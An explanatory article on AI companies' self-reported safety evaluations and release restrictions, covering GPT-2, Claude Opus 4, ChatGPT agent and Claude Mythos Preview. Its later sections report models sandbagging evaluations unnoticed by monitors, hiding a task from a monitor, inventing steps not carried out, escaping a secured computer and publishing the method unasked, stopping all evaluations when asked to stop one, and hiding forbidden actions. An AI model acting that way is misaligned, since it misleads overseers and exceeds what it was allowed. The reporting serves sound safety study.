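# Self-reported safety evaluations by AI companies and decisions to restrict a model

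## How a company tests its own model and decides on its release

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release. They publish part of what they find, and they use the findings to decide whether to offer a model to everyone, limit it or hold it back. A company's own account of these tests is a self-report. The most familiar form is the system card, which usually appears on release day and covers a model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. Laws in a few places now require some of this reporting, but companies still mostly pick the tests, run them and judge the results themselves.

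The company that tests a model knows more about it than anyone else, because it has the training data, the unfinished versions and the version without safeguards. It also profits from the release, and each week of delay means lost sales and perhaps a lost lead over rivals. An outside examiner would not face that pressure, but would usually have far less information about the model.

### From the first snapshot to the system card

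Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, largely because the model was skilled at attacking software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model covers the whole process from training onward.

During training, engineers save copies of the model (snapshots) and test them. They also keep a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards and does not refuse dangerous requests. Early results suggested that Mythos Preview would be a large jump, and Anthropic was concerned that the model might damage its internal systems. For the first time, it therefore held a 24-hour alignment review (a check on whether the model behaves as its developers intend) before opening an early version to wide use by its staff. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February. The review was internal, and Anthropic alone would have decided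 whether to stop the model at that stage. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a similar check. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation that comes before internal use.

Internal use also tested both the model and Anthropic's safety processes. The company found some of the problems in those processes only after staff had worked with the model, and it admitted that oversights it discovered late had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do.

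Anthropic then ran formal capability tests. It ran automated tests on several snapshots of the model, with and without safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test. Work with human experts takes longer, so Anthropic used a helpful-only version from an earlier snapshot for it, and relied on the automated scores to argue that this version was about as capable as the final one. Some of the experts did red-teaming, which means they tried to get harmful help from the model. In a separate trial, biology PhD graduates used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. None produced a plan without critical flaws, whereas specialists could consistently construct largely feasible ones. The chemical weapons red team had two experts, which is a small panel for such an important judgement.

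Outside testers, including government bodies, examined the model for cyberattack skills, loss of control, weapons and manipulation. Anthropic included their results in its own risk assessment, so the testers had an advisory role and no veto. OpenAI commits to less. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), third parties evaluate a model's abilities if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and such testing is "available and feasible". OpenAI has sometimes gone well beyond that commitment. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI said it gave more than 100 outside red-teamers access to snapshots of GPT-4o, its 2024 model, for several months before launch.

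After testing a model, Anthropic's specialists write up their findings, colleagues criticise them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's safety policy, decides how the new model changes the company's published view of its risks. Anthropic also issues wider Risk Reports every three to six months. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final decisions on these reports, including on any plans to develop or deploy models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that appoints some of the directors, receive each report after the two approve it. Their own approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway. At least 200 employees see the unredacted text.

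At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. In both companies, safety staff can object, but executives who are also responsible for revenue can overrule or outvote them. Arrangements at other companies are less clear. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the written policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and often could not tell who held the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, while Anthropic scored 75%. These scores cover only written policies, and practice may be better or worse.

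Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

The public finds out last. Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, six weeks after its staff started using the model and after the company had decided who else would get access.

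### What a capability test can show

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm or, more often, a task that stands in for it. OpenAI, for example, divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages, from the idea to the release of the agent, and tests whether the model can supply the sensitive knowledge each stage needs, such as how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. For its automated tests, it decides in advance what score would suggest danger. Slower studies, with experts or laboratory work, then check whether the automated scores accurately reflect what the model can do. These evaluations do not measure how likely an attack is, which also depends on safeguards, access to materials and whether anyone wants to try.

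A model's score depends on how hard the testers try to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation. Testers can remove refusals, give the model search engines and other software tools, let it reason at length, and rewrite the instructions after each failure. Anthropic did all of these with Mythos Preview. But in a log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) records its October 2024 admission that some of its earlier tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the resulting error was probably small.

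Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. A company reports the best result its staff got from the set-ups they tried, but safety depends on the best result anyone will ever get, including people with better tools two years later. The reported result can't be higher than that, unless the model saw the test questions in training, and nobody knows how much lower it is. A model that breaks into a test system has therefore shown that it can, but a failure shows only that the model failed under those conditions. OpenAI accordingly treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Anthropic's 2023 policy tried to quantify the gap, calling for using 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the danger level. Anthropic dropped both figures in October 2024, conceding that the science could not support a precise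 buffer.

A model may also fail an evaluation on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that when testers pushed its model GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without the monitors noticing. This is evidence that the model can sandbag, but not that it tends to do so without such pressure. Still, evaluators can no longer trust a low score on the grounds that someone reading the model's written reasoning would catch it holding back.

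A model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks an ability, so companies often ask whether they can rule the ability out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced tighter internal controls on Astra when the company had not established that the model had reached the highest danger level but could not rule it out. Ruling out abilities is getting harder. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its policy's two thresholds for automating AI research, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, but added that such judgements had become more subjective than it would like. The difficulty was wider with Mythos Preview, which reached the top of the scale on many of Anthropic's most objective tests. That left trends in past performance and the impressions of staff, both of which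 Anthropic called unreliable.

### From a result to a decision

A safety framework is a company's written policy on how to respond to such results. It relies mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards or stop.

OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model could widen existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI may release such a model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model could open a new route to such harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during its development as well. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be adequate at this level, it is to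 halt further development.

This process requires judgement at two points. The Safety Advisory Group first decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, weighing test scores with everything else it knows, including doubts about the tests. It then has to decide what "sufficiently" means. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection seems right about release, but the instruction to halt is firmer. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. The framework dates from April 2025, when OpenAI expected to revise it before any model became Critical.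 In August 2026, OpenAI was still promising that revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, eleven days after finding that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

Anthropic has moved further from fixed rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. For each kind of danger, Anthropic had to determine whether a model needed the next "AI Safety Level", a set bundle of safeguards. Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026, the day staff began using Mythos Preview. Under it, Anthropic still has to state whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk and on explaining in its Risk Reports why the benefits justify that risk. Version 3 also separates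 what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone.

Anthropic's stated reason is that if one careful company pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence of being well ahead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has made a strong case for safety and its own protections fall short of theirs. It remains free to pause in other cases. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that the old policy read as unconditional, and that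 a conditional promise could have been written as one from the start. The wording of version 2.2 supports the commenter, so Anthropic gave up a promise that others may have relied on, even if its new argument is right.

The change in how thresholds are worded and read is easier to defend. In April 2026 Anthropic conceded that, on "a very literal reading" of its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to people seeking such weapons, just by making them more productive. It judged that this reading missed the real danger, concluded that the threshold had not been crossed, and rewrote it in May. A model now meets the threshold if it can substitute for the scarce experts a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit.

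The threshold for automated research has been similarly difficult to apply. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress. Anthropic explains that if models normally improve ninefold a year in effective scale, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. In a July 2026 revision, it added that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other causes slow it down enough to keep the overall pace steady. Both readings are defensible, but Anthropic wrote, interpreted and amended the rule used to judge its own model, and outsiders can follow its reasoning only because it published it. Because fewer consequences are fixed in advance, more depends on the quality of the company's report.

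### Restrictions, and what a report has to do with them

Release or no release is seldom the whole choice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides safeguards among research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a company can restrict a model at any of these stages:

- It can pause training. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in summer 2026, after agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. It held back its largest planned run for longer.
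- It can limit internal deployment, by confining the model to isolated computers, monitoring what it does or barring some uses by staff.
- It can delay the release while it builds safeguards.
- It can grant trusted access, meaning access for vetted users only. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work.
- It can release the model but close off some abilities, usually with classifiers, which are programs that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones.
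- It can narrow or withdraw access after release.

Safety decisions are moving earlier in a model's development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards.

A company's assessment of its own model can lead it to restrict that model, as happened at OpenAI with Astra. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its staff had reached their conclusion about Astra the night before, and that it was pausing internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

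A report can also justify a decision the company has already made. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) both announced the coming release and presented the evidence that the safeguards were good enough. Such a document may be entirely accurate, but it is unlikely to include a case against the launch.

A company's evaluation can also inform decisions by others, such as a government considering limits, a software maintainer deciding what to repair first, or a rival about to train a similar model. Anthropic wrote a full system card for a model that the public could not use, in part to document the model's abilities and guide later releases.

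One document often serves more than one of these purposes. Outsiders have trouble distinguishing what caused a decision from what was used to justify it, because the company writes the account of both, usually after the decision. It helps to check the dates and whether the company's framework required the restriction. Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview because of the test findings, although its policy did not require it to.

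## GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Opus 4 in 2025

The first well-known case of a company withholding a language model for fear of misuse is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained it on the text of 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue an opening for a page or more in fairly coherent prose. The company published a paper and a version 8% of the full size, but withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code.

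OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that the model could be used to produce misleading news articles, impersonate people, and write fake social media posts, spam and phishing messages. The evidence was thin. OpenAI showed hand-picked writing samples, some benchmark scores, and a demonstration in which it adapted the model to write Amazon reviews. It estimated that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and often did poorly on technical ones. It had not yet measured whether readers would believe the text, and it had set no threshold for how much ability was too much. OpenAI called its decision to restrict the model an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and admitted that other researchers could build the same thing. It hoped to limit who did so first and to give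 the field time to discuss what to do.

### The staged release and the replications

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions of GPT-2 over time and watching how people used each one. It released a version about a quarter of the full size that month and one half the full size in August. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied the unreleased full model, which gave OpenAI some of the evidence it had lacked in February. Cornell University researchers found that 72% of one group of readers considered GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had first selected some of the GPT-2 articles. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. It also reported that programs for detecting machine-written text were at most about 95% accurate, while practical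 use would probably need at least 99.9%.

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated how long withholding the model would keep others from copying it. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) wrote that a copy would cost roughly $100,000 and that the delay would be a couple of months or more. He welcomed the delay, but he most feared misuse by a foreign government running a disinformation campaign. Such a government could easily pay that much, while the small organisations that might build defences could not.

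By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size copy. Later that month, a team at Brown University published one. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to replicate, and put their copy online for anyone to use. Vanya Cohen told MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large models were the best available tools for detecting their own output. Copying was not trivial, though. Connor Leahy, who made another full-size replication, conceded in *Addendum* that it performed significantly worse than the original. OpenAI's secrecy seems to have delayed the public release of a full-size model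 of this kind by about six months.

OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019. It reported that readers in a Cornell survey gave the full version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-size version and 6.07 for the quarter-size one. The small difference between the half-size and full versions made the company more inclined to release the model. It had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Two other findings weighed against release. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies, and OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on. If such a detector also flagged 5% of genuine articles, and one article in a hundred were fake, most of the articles it flagged would be genuine.

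OpenAI's research had not shown that the original fear was wrong, but withholding the model had become less useful because a replica was already public and other developers had released larger models. The lack of visible misuse is only modest evidence against that fear, because OpenAI admitted that it could not see every threat. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, looked back on the decision. Clark compared it to a financial trade, in which someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. By 2024, training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch cost about $20.

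### Publicity stunt or trial of a norm

Many researchers thought OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 to get attention. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, creator of the Keras programming library, was among those calling the decision a fear-mongering publicity stunt. Outsiders also could not fully verify the results. In TechTalks' *Why OpenAI’s fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019), machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton described GPT-2 as a "science-as-usual step forward" that any of tens of equally strong laboratories might have made within a month or two. OpenAI had also courted the press. According to The Next Web, it briefed selected journalists in advance on condition that they publish nothing before a set time, a common practice that ensures many stories appear at once.

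The best defence at the time came from Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student who had been an intern at OpenAI and knew some of the people involved. In *OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Lowe (2019) did not claim to know the company's motives. He granted that OpenAI stood to gain money and influence from the coverage, and that outsiders had to take its word that it cared about the effects of its research. But he argued that its motives mattered less than the field's lack of an agreed way to handle research that was dangerous to publish, which somebody would produce sooner or later.

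The following months gave this defence some support. OpenAI publicly discussed its strategy after six months, as it had promised. Hugging Face adopted staged releases for its own models, as did the Allen Institute for AI, working with the University of Washington. Oren Etzioni, the Allen Institute's head, still told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Clark said that the field would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed. A company can want both publicity and a new norm, and here the publicity helped spread the norm. The more serious weakness was that OpenAI had barely measured the danger it asked people to believe in.

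### Why companies turned to safeguards

Staged release did not catch on. *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, from the technology news site The Decoder, describes how the industry instead settled on testing a model, adding protections and then releasing it. OpenAI offered GPT-3, the next model in the series, through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model without receiving a copy of it. Red-teaming, system cards and safety frameworks followed over the next few years.

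The GPT-2 episode helps to explain why. Withholding the model gave only a delay, which rivals could end at any time by releasing a similar one, and it prevented useful work as well as misuse. In 2019, releasing a model meant handing over its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, and OpenAI could not take them back once people had downloaded them. With an API, the company keeps the weights, so it can block some requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It can also charge for every request. Commercial interest and safety therefore both favored APIs, which probably did more to make them the usual choice than any argument about publication norms. Not every company took this approach. Meta released its LLaMA models openly, and a developer that gives away the weights loses most of these controls.

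Three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic. In May 2025, Anthropic began selling Claude Opus 4 to the public with extra protections switched on, because it could not show that the model was safe without them.

### Claude Opus 4 and the uplift trial

Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4. These were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the company's policy, the protections could apply without proof that a model had this ability. Anthropic explained at the launch that they also applied when it had not yet determined that a model was far enough below the threshold.

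Anthropic therefore used most of its tests to try to rule out the danger. Tests that could show a model had crossed the threshold were harder to run and usually needed human volunteers. The most important of these was an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a task with the model's help than without it.

Anthropic described the set-up in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

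The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Dividing by the control group's score gives an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had reached 1.53 in an earlier round. Every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one critical mistake.

Anthropic had calculated that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was about 2.5, but Anthropic judged this too close to the threshold to rule out the danger. The figures support its caution. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 63 ÷ 22, or about 2.9. With at most ten people in a group and margins of 13 points around both averages, chance could easily produce a three-point difference.

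No result could have reached the upper line, an uplift of 5, because the control score was 25% and even a perfect score of 100% would give an uplift of only 4. Anthropic also gave an alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gap of 80 percentage points, no result could have reached it either, since the largest possible gap was 75. The trial could fail to rule out that Opus 4 was over the threshold, but it had little or no way of showing that it was.

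The other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model for three days and reported substantially greater risk in some parts of the process, along with errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons. The threshold for concern was 27, and two older Claude models had scored 18. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling the danger out and one above 80% as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other, counting several attempts. A multiple-choice virology test was no longer informative, because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the human experts on it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk had quickly become too easy for models.

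Anthropic's handling of Sonnet 4 shows how much these decisions depended on judgement. The model scored 55% and about 64% on the virology tasks, which was also too high for that test to rule out the danger. Anthropic still released it under the older protections, mainly because it was much less helpful than Opus 4 in the uplift trial and in the specialists' assessment. The trial had used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the final one. The decision may well have been right, but "cannot rule out" was Anthropic's own judgement of the evidence as a whole.

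This evidence was thin, but Anthropic had gone further than its rivals. In a July 2025 comparison of seven AI companies, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind.

### What Anthropic restricted

Anyone could buy access to Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic restricted a narrow range of its answers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the classifiers that blocked these answers, at first only on biological weapons. They were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's safeguards and would let an attacker extract help over a long project. Anthropic did not try to block isolated facts that are easy to find elsewhere. Organisations doing legitimate work in sensitive fields could apply for exemptions, subject to a check. Anthropic also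 paid outsiders to report jailbreaks. They and other testers found a few that might have worked, and the company said it could fix them.

The second half of ASL-3 covered theft of the model's weights, since a thief could run the model without any classifiers. Anthropic listed more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to approve access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data meant that copying such a large file unnoticed would be slow. The controls were aimed at criminals and other non-state attackers.

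After launching Sonnet 3.7 earlier in the year, Anthropic had already decided to put the stronger ASL-3 protections on its next top model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted practice in running them before they were needed. The tests of Opus 4 gave Anthropic a reason to carry out this plan and ruled out the need for the next level up. Had the results been clearly reassuring, Anthropic might still have launched the model under ASL-3, because its policy allowed it to use more protection than a model needed.

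### ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI classified as High for biological risk. Under OpenAI's framework, High means the ability to give meaningful help to novices who want to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" of this ability and chose the classification as a precaution. OpenAI released the product with the safeguards its framework requires for a High model.

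The company had no uplift trial to rely on. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent without safeguards. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, but that real novices would still need laboratory skills and judgement. Some of its errors could have delayed a semi-experienced attacker by months. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four, while o3, an OpenAI model from earlier that year, averaged 1.5. On many other tests, the two performed about equally.

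OpenAI's main argument was that its earlier models had already been on the cusp of High, and that several improvements, each minor by itself, could together carry a model over the threshold. In November 2019 the company had reasoned the other way, treating the small increase in credibility between the last two versions of GPT-2 as a point in favour of release. The later reasoning is better, because a company that compares each model only with the one before can pass any threshold without ever seeing a large step. Applied strictly, it should probably have covered o3 as well, which OpenAI had released without the High classification although it was apparently almost as capable. OpenAI went on to give GPT-5's reasoning model the same precautionary classification.

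### Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out

OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 was already of this type, since the company held the model back without knowing whether it was dangerous. By 2025, the companies had added a written rule about who has to prove what. Under a rule that demands proof of danger, a company may release a model until somebody demonstrates harm, so gaps in the testing favour release. The newer rule instead treats doubt about the tests as a reason for protection, which makes sense when tests usually understate what a model can do and a mistake could start a pandemic.

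The rule also protects against deadline pressure. Anthropic noted that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold, which is also when the company most wants to launch. Without the rule, the company would have to choose between delaying a product for months of further study and declaring it safe on incomplete evidence. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers.

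The main objection is that the company never has to find out whether the model is dangerous. Once the protections are on, it can sell the model, and it has little reason to run a better trial, which would cost money and might produce unwelcome results. The company gets credit for caution without having to say that its product is dangerous. Later evidence can't easily prove the decision wrong, because the company never made a refutable claim about the danger. Governments and other developers learn that Anthropic was unsure about Opus 4, but they also need to know how much a novice could do with it, and the decision doesn't tell them.

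The rule also means that when a company has not ruled out a danger, its argument for safety depends on the safeguards working. If it had ruled the danger out, it could say that the model lacks the ability, and it would hardly matter if a user got past the safeguards. Outsiders judging whether Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent was safe to release should therefore examine the tests of the classifiers at least as closely as the biology scores.

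How much these objections matter depends on how burdensome the precaution is. Anthropic expected its classifiers to add only moderately to the cost of running the model and to block a few legitimate requests by mistake. Even a small chance of preventing a mass-casualty attack justifies that burden, and it would have been foolish to wait for certainty. The same reasoning gives much less support to heavier restrictions, such as limiting a model to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in 2026, or slowing its development, as OpenAI did when it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks. With these restrictions, the company and everyone who would have used the model lose much more if the danger turns out not to be real.

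Anthropic kept studying whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. In May 2025, it said it would continue the evaluation and might remove or adjust the protections if the model was below the threshold, but it set no date. In September, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) still described the protections as precautionary and acknowledged that written plans are an imperfect substitute for laboratory work. The company's only laboratory trial so far, in 2024, had eight participants and used an older model and basic procedures. Claude gave no visible advantage, but the people without it also did surprisingly well, which suggests that practical skill may be less of a barrier than many experts assume. By September 2025, Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study.

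## Claude Mythos Preview: withheld on the company's own findings

Anthropic's precautions with Claude Opus 4 cost it little, because it could still sell the model to anyone. In April 2026, the company gave up a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at attacking software, although Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to.

### Six weeks inside the company

During the 24-hour alignment review, Anthropic kept the model out of tools that would let it work by itself on company computers, and only a small group could test it. Teams ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel. In one, they replayed a week of real coding requests from staff. In another, security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, and it refused. The teams also found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden task without a monitor noticing,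 and that it sometimes invented steps it had not carried out. Research leaders read a combined recommendation and allowed internal use, which began on 24 February.

The most serious problems Anthropic recorded were a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In another incident, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it stopped everyone's evaluations. Early versions also seemed to hide actions they had recognised as forbidden, in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions.

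Anthropic believes that these were reckless attempts to finish a task, without a hidden goal, and that later training greatly reduced them. But it acknowledged that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it gave them to staff. The review had focused on blatant failures because it was short, and its automated tests could not reproduce the very long working sessions in which the problems occurred.

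Several companies had been using the model for weeks before the announcement, and a draft blog post about it had leaked. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributed the leak to human error and a misconfigured publishing system. The draft warned that coming models would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. On 7 April, Anthropic published the system card, a separate report on the risk that the model would misbehave, a technical account of its cyber tests and a plan for restricted access.

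### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the plan Project Glasswing. The company's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms limited use of the model to cybersecurity, such as finding and fixing flaws in their own products and in open-source software, or testing their defences with simulated attacks.

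Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

Because it had vetted the users, Anthropic did not block their requests. It used classifiers only to monitor for misuse, such as writing a computer worm. The arrangement therefore depended on choosing the right organisations and on those organisations guarding their access. Within about three weeks, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to the model, according to AI Productivity.

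On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before joining. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many rivals would have similar models within six to twelve months and might release them without protections. As with GPT-2, withholding the model could only provide time before similar models were released, but in this case the company had a plan for using that time. In October Anthropic moved the partners into a wider scheme with three levels of access, which security professionals can apply to join.

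### What the model could do

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program should prevent. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Claude Mythos Preview, was good at finding flaws but very poor at exploiting them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic researchers, gives Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits as a primary reason for its limited release.

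The clearest comparison comes from a test on version 147 of Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. Opus 4.6 had found crashes in it, and Mozilla had fixed the underlying flaws in the next version. Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 groups and gave the model five attempts starting from each group, 250 in all. To succeed, the model had to turn a crash into an exploit that read a secret and copied it somewhere else. Attempts that gained only partial control received half marks.

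Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts at an earlier form of this test. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. If those counts come from the 250 attempts, it succeeded in 72% of them and gained at least partial control in 84%.

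None of the 181 exploits would have taken over an ordinary user's computer, because the test used only the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, without the browser's sandbox and other defences. Almost all of them also relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed the crashes that came from those flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Its gain over Opus 4.6 was greater in reliability than in the range of flaws it could exploit. It exploited four different flaws in total, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and did so unreliably.

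A second test covered about 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic ran each model once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points and graded the worst crash it could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never got higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, complete control of the program's operation, on ten fully updated targets.

Anthropic's staff also used the model to look for zero-days, flaws that a program's maintainers do not know about. Because nobody knew of these flaws, the model could not have learned them from its training data. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found it took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

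The most worrying finding about misuse may be that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for a way to take over a program remotely and had a working exploit the next morning. Anthropic did not report how often this worked. An outside tester found that the model could not discover any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

### A decision the policy did not require

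In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic stated that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It also concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Both statements seem at first to conflict with treating the model as too dangerous to sell.

The low rating reflects only the dangers that Anthropic's policy covers. The policy sets thresholds for four: known chemical and biological weapons, new weapons of these kinds, sabotage by the model itself, and the automation of research. It sets none for people using a model to break into computers. Anthropic reported its cyber tests in a separate chapter, without an overall risk rating. The policy also reserves the word "catastrophic" for the very worst outcomes, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A wave of attacks on hospitals and banks could do terrible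 damage without meeting that definition. The low rating therefore did not cover whether the model was safe to release to the public, although someone who read only the summary could easily think it did.

For legal compliance, Anthropic uses a lower threshold, which includes more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in financial damage. It has estimated that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. A 0.2% increase would add $1 billion, though probably spread over many incidents.

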